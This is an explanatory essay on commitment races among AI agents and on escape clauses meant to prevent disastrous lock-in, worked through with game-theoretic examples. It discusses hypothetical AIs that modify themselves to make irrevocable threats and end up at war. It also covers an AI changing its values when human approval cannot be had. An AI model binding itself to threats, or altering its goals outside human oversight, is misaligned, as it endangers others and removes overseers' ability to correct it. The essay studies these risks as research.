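# Escape clauses as a safeguard against commitment races among AI agents

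## What is a commitment race, and what is an escape clause?

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, so all of them commit earlier than is good for the group. The idea comes from game theory, and AI safety researchers took it up because AI agents may come to bargain over large stakes and may be able to bind themselves more firmly than any person can. If two agents commit without knowing of each other's commitments, they can end up in a conflict that neither wanted and neither can call off. One proposed safeguard is an escape clause, a condition that an agent writes into its commitment at the start and that frees it from all or part of the commitment if the condition is met.

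### Commitment and credibility

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, defines commitment and credibility. An actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that backing out becomes impossible or carries a penalty. The commitment is credible when other actors believe it will follow through.

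The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each wants the other to swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, assigns a payoff of 0 to a driver who gets their way, −1 to a driver who yields, and −10 to each driver in a crash. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, the second driver can choose only between −1 and −10, and swerves. The first driver wins by giving up the option to swerve. If the first driver had thrown the wheel out in secret, the commitment would not have been credible, and the second driver would have had no new reason to yield.

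Macé and colleagues also work out when such a gambit is worth the risk. Suppose a normal opponent foresees what the driver will do and responds in its own interest, while a "crazy" one drives straight whatever happens. A policy of never swerving scores 0 against the normal opponent and −10 against the crazy one, so it is worth −10*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of meeting the crazy one. A policy of swerving whenever the other drives straight scores −1 against both, because the normal opponent foresees the swerve and drives straight. Never swerving is therefore better as long as *p* is below one in ten. An opponent that has just thrown out its own steering wheel also counts as crazy, because it can no longer swerve.

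Most disputes are over shares, and the demand game is a closer model of those. Two agents each claim a share of a pie of 100. If the claims total 100 or less, each agent gets what it claimed; otherwise, both get nothing. In this example, each agent can lock itself into demanding 60, but the other can verify the lock only after a delay. If only one agent locks in, the other finds out and does best to settle for 40. If both lock in during the delay, their claims total 120 and both get nothing.

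Suppose that two agents with no locks would split the pie evenly, and let *q* be the chance that the other agent has already locked in its 60. Locking yields 60(1 − *q*) on average. Waiting yields 50 if the other agent has also waited and 40 if it has locked, or 50 − 10*q* on average. Locking is better whenever *q* is below one fifth. Mutual restraint is therefore unstable, since an agent that expects the other to wait gains 10 by locking. If both lock one time in five, neither can do better by changing how often it locks. They then destroy the pie in one meeting out of 25, and each averages 48 instead of 50.

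That loss is mild, but the calculation assumes that both agents judge the odds correctly. If each puts *q* at one in ten, both lock and lose everything every time. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 sketch of how AIs with commitment powers might negotiate, DiGiovanni allows for a delay in communicating commitments and doesn't assume that each agent has accurate beliefs about what the other has committed to. Under those conditions, there is an ordinary risk that both agents lock.

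### Why agents would hurry

The term "commitment race" comes from *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019). The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their options. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, using the word in a narrower sense than philosophers do. Such an agent ignores how its options arose, even if they resulted from someone's past misconduct.

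An agent like this is a bully, because it will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. The same reasoning makes it a coward, because it gives in to a credible threat whenever that would be less bad than having the threat carried out. It does so even if the other side created the threat to extract a concession, since it considers only what will happen next. Reputation normally keeps both tendencies in check. Even a consequentialist child, for example, will not hand over its lunch money if doing so invites more bullying tomorrow. But in some encounters the stakes are too high, or the effects on reputation too small, for this restraint to work.

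If everyone is both bully and coward, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the rest do. Kokotajlo adds that repeated interaction does not reliably prevent this, because a repeated game can have many stable outcomes, some of them very lopsided (a game theory result known as the folk theorem).

Moving "first" here means committing before learning of the other agents' commitments, whichever commitment comes earlier in time. Each agent learns about the others on its own timeline, and its choice at any point adapts to the commitments it knows of by then. An agent that commits in March after predicting what its rival will commit to in June has therefore moved second. This means that knowledge of an opponent can be a handicap. An agent that studies its rival, or just thinks hard about what the rival is likely to do, may discover a commitment that puts it under pressure to adapt. It can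 avoid this by making its own commitment before it starts to study or predict the rival.

The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more about the world and each other before committing to anything, but each does better individually by committing while it still knows little. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a pot or let it grow. Each has a motive to take the larger share before the other does, so the pot stays small. The same motive to act early explains how an agent can be very intelligent by the time a stupid commitment takes effect, having made it earlier, when it had thought less.

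Good intentions do not help much, because agents can hold different reasonable definitions of a fair deal. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give. The Nash solution picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

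The two standards often agree, but not always. Suppose, in the pie of 100, that agent A values every slice equally while agent B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each agent 50. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the most A could hope for is 100 and the most B could hope for is 50, so A should get about 67 and B about 33. If A has locked in Kalai–Smorodinsky and B has locked in Nash, each regards the other's claim as bullying and has already arranged to punish it. In Kokotajlo's story, the agents meet many years later and are locked into all-out war.

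An agent can commit to many things at once by becoming updateless, which means following the plan it would have chosen at the outset, whatever it has observed since. In Chicken against an opponent that can predict it, an updateless agent keeps going straight even if it sees the opponent going straight. The opponent foresees this and swerves, so the updateless agent gets 0, whereas a more responsive agent would have got −1. Macé and colleagues conclude that agents known to be updateless have an advantage in a commitment race, and they worry that early AI systems will face pressure to become updateless before they have thought of some of the relevant possibilities.

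People disagree about whether a well-designed agent would get caught in such a race. An agent doesn't have to give in to every unfair demand. For example, an agent that regards an even split as fair could accept a demand for 60 with a probability just under five in six. The demander can then expect just under 50, so it gains nothing by committing early instead of asking for half. This policy works against opponents that know of it before they commit. But an opponent may commit first, guessing that it will meet an agent more willing to give in, and learn of the policy only afterwards. Those two lose the whole pie about one time in six. Kokotajlo thinks that disaster is not the default outcome and that the problem may turn out not to be a big one, but that the stakes are high enough to deserve far more thought than people have given them.

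### Why binding is easier for software

People are bad at making binding commitments, which is mostly a good thing. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been physically able to make any commitment she liked. An AI agent may be able to do roughly that by changing its own code. Kokotajlo also expects that some AI bullies will be harder to retaliate against than human ones, and that reputation may restrain them less.

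States have already built machines to get around human weakness of will. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. It made retaliation credible by leaving little chance to override the system once it was triggered. Hammond and colleagues use the case to show that the power to commit is dual-use, because a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible and can lock in mistakes.

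Software may also be able to prove what it has committed to. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that shield a running program even from the machine's operator. The hardware can give an outsider cryptographic proof of which code is running inside, through a procedure called remote attestation. Human negotiators cannot offer comparable proof. The proof has limits, since researchers have extracted secrets from these environments through side-channel attacks, which use clues such as timing and patterns of memory access. Schemes in which agents read each other's code are also less reliable when an agent cannot inspect all of the code or when someone changes it after the inspection.

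Even someone who knows which AI model is running may not know what it will do. DiGiovanni lists interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's inner workings) among the things AIs might develop to make their commitments verifiable. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues judged that agents able to make real commitments were not yet widespread.

### The escape clause

Computer scientists who study systems of many agents already have a notation with a place for an exit. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of AI agents that promise what they cannot deliver, draws on that earlier work to define a commitment as a list of six things:

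$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$$

Under a commitment, agent *x* owes agent *y* the action α within the time window δ once the condition φ holds, unless the escape clause ρ releases *x*. In everyday life, the other party can often grant a release just by saying so, as when a friend lets someone off a promise. A bargaining agent can't rely on this, because the other party would gladly release it from a threat at any time, so the agent has to decide in advance what counts as a release.

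An escape clause therefore has three parts. The first is the trigger, the event or finding that brings the clause into effect. It might concern the opponent, the outside world or the agent's own understanding. The second is the judge, who decides whether the trigger has occurred. The third is what the agent does once released from its commitment. In the demand game, an agent might commit to demanding 60 unless a server that both sides trust certifies that the opponent had locked in an incompatible demand before it could verify the agent's, in which case the agent demands 50.

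Each part matters. If the agent judges the trigger for itself, its opponent may suspect that it will find the trigger whenever that is convenient, and so have less reason to yield to the demand for 60. The third part is also easy to get wrong. When two agents with this clause meet, both drop to 50 and they split the pie. Against a locked opponent, one whose commitment has no escape clause, dropping to 50 achieves nothing, because 50 and 60 still add up to 110. A clause that let the agent take whatever remained would get it 40.

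An agent with an escape clause must still hold firm in every case the clause does not cover, whereas an uncommitted agent can yield whenever yielding looks best, and its opponent knows this. The difference can blur if the clause is too broad, since an agent that may yield "if holding firm turns out badly" has hardly committed to anything. An agent that uses its clause is not breaking its word, because it is doing what it said it would do. It would break its word by backing out in a case its commitment did cover, which would give others reason to doubt its next commitment.

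The release is also distinct from the condition φ under which the agent must act. "I will retaliate if you attack" is a conditional commitment with no escape clause. Adding "unless an inspector we both accept finds that the attack was an accident" gives it one. A logician could combine the two conditions into one, but keeping them separate makes it easier to ask what the escape clause adds and what drawbacks it has.

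Escape clauses are meant to prevent disastrous lock-in by giving agents that committed too early, and with too little thought, a way to back out when their commitments conflict. The objection is that the other side can see the clause too. An opponent that knows an agent will back down under certain conditions has less to fear from pressing harder, and one that wanted a firm promise may walk away.

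## What can release an agent from its commitment?

Proposals for escape clauses rely on six kinds of trigger. For an agent that demands 60 of a pie of 100, they give these rules:

| Trigger | Rule | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| A new consideration | Demand 60, unless something comes up that the agent had not thought of and that would have changed its demand. Then demand what it would have chosen with that in mind. | The agent |
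| The other side committed first | Demand 60, unless the other side locked in its demand earlier. Then take what that demand leaves. | A trusted record of when each side locked in |
| A clash of demands | Demand 60, unless the other side has locked in more than 40. Then demand 50. | Anyone who can verify both demands |
| The end of a waiting period | Announce a demand for 60. After 30 days, withdraw it or make it final. | A clock, then the agent |
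| A good reason | Demand 60, unless a trusted reasoning process or a human overseer finds good reason to ask for less. Then demand what they advise. | The process or the overseer |
| A fixed price | Demand 60, unless the agent gives up a deposit of 20. Then take what the other side leaves. | Whoever holds the deposit |

### Triggers that a record can settle

A clash is the easiest trigger to check, because it only takes adding two numbers. An opponent can also easily set it off by locking in any demand above 40. Under the rule in the table, an opponent that would otherwise have settled for 40 can lock in 50 and get 50.

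*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers a clause of this kind, in which two AIs each demand 60 percent unless they verify that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that the clause would be enough, because each AI might expect the other to exploit it by demanding more, and so keep its own commitment unconditional. Renegotiation programs respond to the same trigger but keep the original demand, switching to a better outcome only if the opponent uses the same kind of program.

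The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) ended by defending a modest version of this idea. It first claimed that an agent can easily resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it has committed. It then reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and made a narrower claim instead, that if the two sides' commitments overlap a little, the proposed scheme keeps the overlap from escalating into disaster.

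A rule based on who committed first has an advantage over the clash rule. If two agents both use it and each has locked in a demand for 60, it releases only the later one, which takes the remaining 40, so nothing is wasted. A reliable record of when each agent committed prevents an opponent from faking an early commitment, but an opponent that does lock in 90 early enough still gets 90.

The record also shows only when each agent committed, so an agent that predicted its rival's demand and adapted to it before committing would still count as first.

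To be released, the agent also has to check the record of who committed first. In the discussion under *The Commitment Races problem*, one commenter pointed out that a driver in Chicken can put on a blindfold, which leaves the other driver no reason to throw out the steering wheel. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to remove the wheel, but each may guess that the other can still see, and then they can still crash. An agent that refuses to check the record runs the same risk, because it never learns that its escape clause applies.

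An opponent cannot shorten a waiting period, but it can wait until the last hour to reveal its own demand, leaving the agent little time to think before deciding. The Boomerang protocol tries to manage this contest over timing. It keeps commitments revocable for a fixed delay and lets each side's final decision depend on the others'.

Payment is also easy to verify. An opponent can't force the agent to pay, but it can make paying worthwhile by holding firm. Suppose the opponent has locked in a demand for 60. An agent that gives up a deposit of 20 and takes the remaining 40 gains 20, while one that holds firm gets nothing. If the deposit were more than 40, the agent would do better to hold firm.

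### Triggers that call for judgment

A record helps less when an agent has misunderstood what it is bargaining over or what others consider fair. Kokotajlo's two warring AIs had this problem because each had locked in its own definition of bullying without allowing for the other's. Commenters on the post suggested several clauses for such cases.

One commenter suggests that the agent commit to its best guess about what counts as bullying and how to punish it, but add a parameter for "I didn't think about X". X would have to be something like the discovery that a reasonable agent might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If any new belief could qualify, nobody would take the threat of punishment seriously. Open-minded updatelessness, proposed by Macé and colleagues, applies a similar idea to all of an agent's plans.

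The agent itself judges whether this trigger has been met, and an outsider would find it hard to check what the agent had or hadn't thought of. The opponent cannot set off the trigger with an idea the agent has already considered, but it can choose which new ideas to mention. If the opponent knows of ten relevant considerations, it can bring up only the one that favors it.

The same commenter then noticed that an "I didn't think about X" clause is no use if the agent has no time to think of X. For example, a seller can say that the deal is off if the buyer thinks about it for more than ten computing cycles, which leaves the buyer with only the choices it worked out beforehand.

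The commenter thought that an agent that had punished someone by mistake could still compensate them and offer proof, at some sacrifice to itself, that it was not bending its rules for convenience. Even this might fail if the other side bases its decision on a short simulation of the agent. A simulation that stops after 100 cycles, for example, would not show that the agent would have apologized on the 101st. Kokotajlo replied that the proposals were pretty good and resembled ones Kokotajlo favored, but that they might have undiscovered flaws and that somebody would still have to make sure an AI followed them.

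Another suggestion was to commit to a procedure instead of a number. When the parties meet, they use their current beliefs to agree on a model of the world, then apply a bargaining solution such as Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. In the running example, the agent would demand 60 unless the other side agreed to settle this way. Committing early would then do less damage, because the outcome would reflect what the agent learned after committing. Neither side could trigger this escape clause alone, though either might try to skew the result by misreporting its beliefs.

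The commenter who proposed this recognized that it solves only part of the problem. The agent still has to decide in advance which bargaining solutions it will accept. If one party accepts only Kalai–Smorodinsky and the other accepts only Nash, they can clash just as Kokotajlo's two AIs did. The agent also has to decide which ways of building the shared model it will accept, and a future partner may have committed to one that the agent would have liked but never thought of. A reply added the case of an otherwise reasonable agent that does not want to agree on a shared model at all.

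To deal with such surprises, the commenter suggested a "deliberation module", a trusted part of the agent that generates and scrutinizes arguments. The agent would follow its chosen procedure unless its opponent offered reasons that convinced the module. This deliberately gives the opponent a lot of influence, because an agent that nobody can persuade cannot learn from its opponent that it has made a mistake.

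The module therefore has to distinguish good reasons from pressure. A commenter who liked the idea said that the module must neither give in to bullying nor bully others. It should reason about universal principles and outcomes that both sides would naturally settle on, not about which choice has the best expected consequences given its current beliefs. A module that reasoned about consequences would have a strong reason to give in to a threat such as "I will ruin us both unless you accept 20".

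A commenter in the discussion made a related suggestion, which was to give the agent a classifier that tests whether someone would be exploiting it in an imagined situation. The agent could improve the test through moral reasoning, but it would also run the test on that reasoning, so that a clever argument could not create a loophole. An opponent able to simulate the agent in detail might still search by brute force for an offer that takes a lot from the agent and passes the test. The commenter proposed that the test count any such search as exploitation, but acknowledged that this fails if the agent does not know that its opponent has a simulation of it.

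### Choosing the exceptions takes time

All these clauses face the same objection. An agent has to choose its exceptions when it commits, and choosing them well takes slow thought, which a commitment race cuts short. The exceptions can therefore be as premature as the demand they are attached to.

A commenter thought that Kokotajlo's post undervalued conditional commitments. The commenter argued that an agent can avoid committing in ignorance by making its commitment depend on the information it has, which gives other agents a reason to correct its mistakes. Someone replied that the agent must still decide which conditions to include, and might not think of all the right ones for a very long time.

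The reply also described a worse possibility. While working out its exceptions, the agent may realize that a certain type of opponent will threaten it no matter what it commits to. If the agent is a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, it will give in by making an exception for that type.

Suppose an agent drafting its demand for 60 out of 100 works out that one rival will lock in a demand for 80 no matter what. Getting 20 is better than getting nothing, so the agent adds the clause "unless the opponent is of this type, in which case accept 20". The clause prevents a clash with this rival by giving it everything it asked for. Other opponents that foresee such an exception have a reason to become the same type.

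The first commenter answered that only humans and badly built AIs would do this, and that no agent that reliably "one-boxes" would. The term comes from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone, as a one-boxer does.

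The other side pointed out that an agent following evidential decision theory, which chooses the act that would be the best news, also takes one box but would still make the exception. The claim might hold for agents that leave the thousand even when both boxes are transparent, because they stick to a good policy after seeing that it no longer benefits them. Even then, it matters whether the opponent will make its threat regardless. The first commenter retreated to the weaker claim that a good decision theory has to deal with threats anyway, and that allowing exceptions does not make this harder.

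That seems right, but it doesn't show that exceptions make the problem easier. An agent that refuses to make an exception for the rival gives other opponents no reason to copy the rival. But if the rival really has locked in 80, both get nothing, just as they would have without the escape clause.

Changing the order in which the agent thinks about things may help more. One suggestion in the discussion was that the agent study bargaining in general before thinking in detail about what hostile agents are likely to do, so that it could choose its exceptions without knowing whom it would be giving in to. This protects the agent from its own cowardice, but it still needs time to think, and an opponent can commit to a demand in the meantime. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* has the same weakness, since it concedes that its scheme depends on both sides being able to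 think clearly about their commitments.

### Conditions on types of event

An agent may not need to foresee every case, because it can tie its escape clause to a type of event. The commenter who defended conditional commitments suggested "unless I find an agent with commitment X". The agent doesn't need to have thought of X, as long as those who care about X can predict how the agent will react when it learns of X. Human oaths have to be rigid because people look for excuses, are hard to predict and can't reliably evaluate complicated rules. The commenter did not expect superintelligent agents to have much trouble with these problems.

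This answers much of the worry about time, because the clause "unless our demands add up to more than 100" is quick to write and covers every opponent the agent could meet, including those whose reasons it could never have guessed.

A condition that covers a broad type of event can also benefit opponents that the agent would want to exclude. Suppose one opponent commits to demanding 60 because it honestly has a different idea of fairness, and another does so because it expects the agent to back down. The demands total 120 in both cases. To release itself only for the first opponent, the agent must specify what an honest disagreement looks like, which brings back the slow thinking. Conditions on types of event work well for recognizing a coming disaster, but less well for deciding which opponents should benefit from the release.

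A broad condition can also depend on an unnoticed assumption. DiGiovanni imagines developers who worry that their AI might drift from its original goals, so they prohibit it from changing its values "without human approval". The exception covers any change that a human might come to favor, so the developers don't have to foresee particular changes. Then a war between AIs wipes out humanity. The surviving AI can't get approval even for a change that would make later conflicts less destructive.

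DiGiovanni suggests adding a second exception, for cases in which the change is a surrogate goal and checking in with humans is impossible. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that opponents will threaten that goal instead of the things the agent originally cared about.

An agent that demands 60 unless its overseer approves less would be stuck with that demand permanently if the overseer disappeared. Its escape clause therefore needs to specify what happens when the overseer doesn't answer. If the clause releases the agent in that case, an opponent can gain by cutting off the agent's contact with the overseer. DiGiovanni's addition reduces this danger by allowing only one kind of change when no human is available, but the AI would still have to judge whether that was the case.

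Having overseers who are alive and reachable may not be enough either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that an AI can try to do what its overseers want and still get into conflicts they would not endorse. It may be bad at cooperating or misunderstand what they want from cooperation. An AI with either problem might not realize that it has anything to ask them.

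## Do escape clauses remove the reason to commit early?

An agent may prefer not to have an escape clause because it worries that opponents will exploit its willingness to drop its demand for 60 after a clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises this objection in a footnote to its April 2026 agenda. If both agents reason this way, neither has a clause when they clash.

The footnote is brief and leaves out the opposing risk, which is that an agent without an escape clause may meet another agent without one. The example below uses illustrative numbers to show this risk.

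### The race with and without a clause

In the demand game for a pie of 100, an agent that commits early to 60 leaves a waiting opponent 40, and two agents that wait get 50 each. If both commit early, then with probability *q* each locks in before it can see the other's commitment, and both get nothing. Otherwise, one of them at random commits first, and the other sees this in time and settles for 40. So *q* depends on how quickly agents can verify each other's commitments, not on how likely an opponent is to commit.

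Against an opponent that commits early, an agent averages 50(1 − *q*) if it also commits early and gets 40 if it waits, so committing early is better when *q* is below 0.2. Against an opponent that waits, committing early is always better, by 60 to 50. If *q* is 0.1, both agents commit early whatever each expects the other to do, and each averages 45, when both could have had 50 by waiting.

When *q* is above 0.2, the risk of a blind clash gives the agents some reason not to commit early. The game becomes Chicken, and neither agent can gain by changing its behavior if each commits early with probability 0.2/*q*. If *q* is 0.5, for example, each commits early 40% of the time.

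If both agents have a clause that applies only to blind clashes and splits the pie equally after one, two early agents average 50 at any *q*. Committing early then beats waiting by 10 against either kind of opponent, yielding 60 instead of 50 against an agent that waits and 50 instead of 40 against one that commits early. The clause therefore removes the losses from blind clashes but keeps the incentive to commit early. When *q* is above 0.2, it even makes the rush worse, because the risk of a clash no longer deters agents that would otherwise have waited.

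Agents that commit early give up the chance to learn something first, even if the rush does no other harm. Suppose two agents would find a better deal, worth 110 or 55 each, if they first studied each other. Either could do better by committing early to a share of 60, so both commit early and split only 100. An escape clause can't recover the lost 10, because it only repairs clashes.

A broader clause could end the rush to commit. If it also covered clashes that an opponent caused on purpose, a waiting agent that saw a demand for 60 could lock in its own demand for 60 and collect 50. Committing early would then gain nothing, because it would no longer put pressure on the other side. But an agent free to choose its clause would prefer the narrow one, which still gets it 60 from opponents that wait.

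### Leaving the clause out

So far, both agents have had to carry the clause. Suppose instead that each early agent decides for itself, without seeing what the other decides. If only one of them has a clause when they clash, they can't split the pie equally, because the other agent cannot go below 60. The agent with the clause takes the remaining 40. The table gives an early agent's average share against another early agent:

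| | Opponent carries the clause | Opponent leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent carries the clause | 50 | 50 − 10*q* |
| Agent leaves it out | 50 + 10*q* | 50 − 50*q* |

Choosing whether to include an escape clause is itself a game of Chicken. An agent does best to leave the clause out if its opponent has one, and to include it if its opponent doesn't. The footnote's conclusion therefore holds only for an agent that thinks its opponent is likely enough to have a clause.

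An agent that leaves the clause out gains 10*q* against an opponent that has one and loses 40*q* against an opponent that doesn't. The gain and loss balance when opponents leave it out one time in five, whatever the value of *q*, because the clause matters only after a blind clash. If both agents leave it out at that rate, both are unconditional in one pairing out of 25. The chance of conflict between two early agents then falls from *q* to 0.04*q*, and each averages 50 − 2*q*.

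In this version, an agent that commits early with an escape clause does at least as well against every kind of opponent as an agent that waits.

The 25-fold drop in conflict exaggerates the benefit where verification is slow, because without clauses the agents would not always have committed early. The next table takes this into account and compares the balanced outcomes of the two games:

| *q* | Chance of conflict, no clauses | Chance of conflict, optional clauses | Average share, no clauses | Average share, optional clauses |
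|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.4% | 45 | 49.8 |
| 0.25 | 16% | 1% | 42 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2% | 46 | 49 |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 48 | 48 |

Escape clauses help most when *q* is small or moderate. If agents that commit early can never see each other in time (*q* = 1), the clauses make no difference, because fear of a clash already prevents as much conflict as they would.

These figures also assume that each agent correctly estimates how likely the other is to have an escape clause. If each believes that nine in ten opponents have one, both leave theirs out and the chance of conflict returns to *q*.

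Haste can have a similar effect. Under the time pressure that *The Commitment Races problem* describes, some agents might lock in a demand before they think to add an escape clause. If fewer than one in five agents do this, the others can compensate by including clauses more often. If half do, a quarter of blind clashes end in conflict even when every other agent includes a clause.

The example also suggests a different motive from the one in the footnote, where an opponent sees the clause and exploits it. In a blind clash, neither agent can see the other's commitment or any clause in it. At most, an agent can guess that agents of this type usually carry one. Its reason to leave out its own clause is then closer to free riding, since one clause is enough to prevent the conflict and the agent that carries it gets the smaller share.

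All of this depends on the agent with the clause being willing to take 40, and that willingness is hard to avoid. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally overlooked that an agent could add an exception for opponents that had bound themselves to an ultimatum before learning of the exception. The exception can't have encouraged those opponents, so yielding to them seems to have no downside. But then binding oneself blindly to an ultimatum may be the winning strategy, at least for agents that don't know it is, and the race may start again.

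A commenter argued that when an agent refuses an ultimatum, it punishes whoever chose to become so inflexible, which makes that choice less common. The writer first thought this could not work if the other side was too simple to simulate the agent, but later accepted that even a simpler mind might foresee part of the agent's reasoning.

An agent could act on the commenter's advice by releasing itself only if its opponent has a clause too. An opponent would then gain nothing by leaving the clause out, because if the two blindly made clashing commitments, both would get nothing. But whenever the agent meets an opponent that really has locked in 60, it gives up the 40 it could have had. Agents would still have a reason to commit early, because doing so would get them 60 from an opponent that waits.

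### Being first to drop the clause

The result changes if one agent can show that it has dropped its clause before the other decides. The second agent then does best to keep its own clause, which gives it an average of 50 − 10*q* instead of 50 − 50*q*. The first agent averages 50 + 10*q*. If only one agent visibly drops its clause, there is no conflict, but both agents want to be the one that does.

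Showing that a clause is gone takes time too. Let *s* be the probability that two agents who both hurry to drop their clauses do so before either sees what the other has done. The payoffs are those of the original race with every gain and loss multiplied by *q*, so the threshold is still 0.2. If *s* is below that, both agents hurry to drop their clauses, and they end up in conflict with probability *q* times *s*. When *q* and *s* are both 0.1, that is one meeting in 100. It would be one in 10 without any clauses, but it was only one in 250 when the agents chose in secret, so letting agents show their choice can make conflict more common.

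Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study irrevocable commitments that can depend on what others have committed to. Choosing among such commitments is itself a game, in which going first is generally an advantage. They illustrate this with the letters of last resort, the secret orders that a new British prime minister writes to submarine commanders in case a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its submarines to attack if the prime minister orders retaliation. Ordering retaliation to deter an attack would then cause one, while forbidding retaliation would leave the country exposed.

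An agent could similarly make its commitment depend on whether its opponent carries an escape clause. It might announce, "I will carry a clause if you do, and otherwise I will hold at 60." The opponent would then do best to carry a clause, and both would average 50. But an agent able to move first could get 50 + 10*q* by dropping its own clause, so it has no selfish reason to make this offer.

Not every game is open to this kind of contest. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the agents commit in. This is trivially true if the equilibrium is already everyone's favorite outcome, but two agents dividing a pie have no outcome they both like best. In other cases, resilience depends on details. They compared two escrow schemes, both designed to hold a buyer's payment until a trade goes through,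 and found only one resilient. In the other, the seller can make a commitment that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive, and so to lose a deposit. They also showed that checking for resilience is intractable in general. It is easy for two agents who can see every move, but agents that lock in blindly don't meet that condition.

To drop an escape clause visibly, an agent must be able to show what its commitment contains. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. If agents can't show what their commitments contain, none of them can win by dropping a clause in public. But two agents that both have clauses also can't confirm to each other after a clash that they have them, and they need to do that before either can safely settle for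 50.

### Cheaper clashes, bigger demands

So far, the early demand in the example has been fixed at 60. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents may demand more from the start if they expect some mechanism to make conflict less severe. It compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

Suppose an agent is sure of getting 60 and considers asking for 70, which would cause a clash with probability *x*. Without an escape clause, a clash yields nothing, so the higher demand averages 70(1 − *x*), which is more than 60 only if *x* is below one in seven. With a clause that yields 50 after a clash, the higher demand averages more than 60 as long as *x* is below one half.

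Higher demands in turn make the clause less effective. If both early agents demand 80, an agent that has a clause when the other doesn't gets only 20 after a clash. Each agent therefore has less to lose by leaving the clause out (20 instead of 40) and more to gain if the other side yields (30 instead of 10). In the balanced outcome, each agent leaves it out three times in five, and the chance of conflict rises from 0.04*q* to 0.36*q*. For any demand *D* above 50, each agent leaves the clause out with probability (*D* − 50)/50. As demands approach 100, this probability approaches 1 and the clause stops preventing conflict.

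*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) gives some reason to expect demands to go that high. It models two players who each either stay flexible or commit to a share at a small cost. Incompatible demands destroy the surplus, and two flexible players divide it according to the status quo. If they play only once, a player demands everything whenever it commits.

A player could demand 60 outright, or could gamble by demanding 100 with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise staying flexible. If the status quo is an even split and the opponent is flexible, the gamble yields 80 on average, which beats 60. If the opponent has committed to more than 40, the demand for 60 yields nothing, while the gamble still leaves the player free, 40 percent of the time, to take what remains. So in a one-off encounter between purely selfish agents, something outside the model would have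 to keep demands at 60, such as a known limit on what the other side will tolerate.

Repeated dealings can also restrain demands. In Pei's main result, each division of the surplus becomes the status quo for the next round. If players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every round. Staying flexible is risky because it may let the other side set a lopsided precedent. Demanding everything is risky because the other side has usually committed to half, which leaves both sides with nothing. An escape clause would weaken the deterrent against demanding everything. If it split the surplus equally after every clash, a player could demand everything and still get at least half.

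*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* tries to avoid this problem by penalizing clashes. In its example, two agents each claim 51 percent of a pie and are prepared to leave the other 49. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49, plus another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47, so they lose 6 points in total over an overlap of 2. Without the extra half-point penalty, an opponent could claim 70 in the hope of meeting an agent that asks for only 30, since it would still keep 49 if it guessed wrong.

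This rule works well for small overlaps, the only kind the post expects between superintelligent agents. But if both agents claim 60, it leaves each with 20. The rule discourages large demands by destroying most of the pie when they clash, but an escape clause is supposed to make such clashes harmless.

Experiments suggest that people do give in to this temptation. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, had pairs of students divide 259 units of experimental money, with 50 pairs in each version of the game. In the first version, either student could break off the talks and leave both with nothing, and 8 percent of negotiations ended that way. In the second, either student could instead send the dispute to an arbitrator, who could impose any split, at a cost of 10 units. Disputes rose to 34 percent, and the median first claim rose from 165 units (64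 percent of the total) to 190 (73 percent).

Cheaper disputes may not explain all of that increase. The arbitrators tended to split the difference between the two sides' claims, which gave bargainers another reason to claim a lot. In 11 of the 12 disputes between a student with a high first claim and one with a lower claim, the arbitrator gave more than half to the student who had claimed more.

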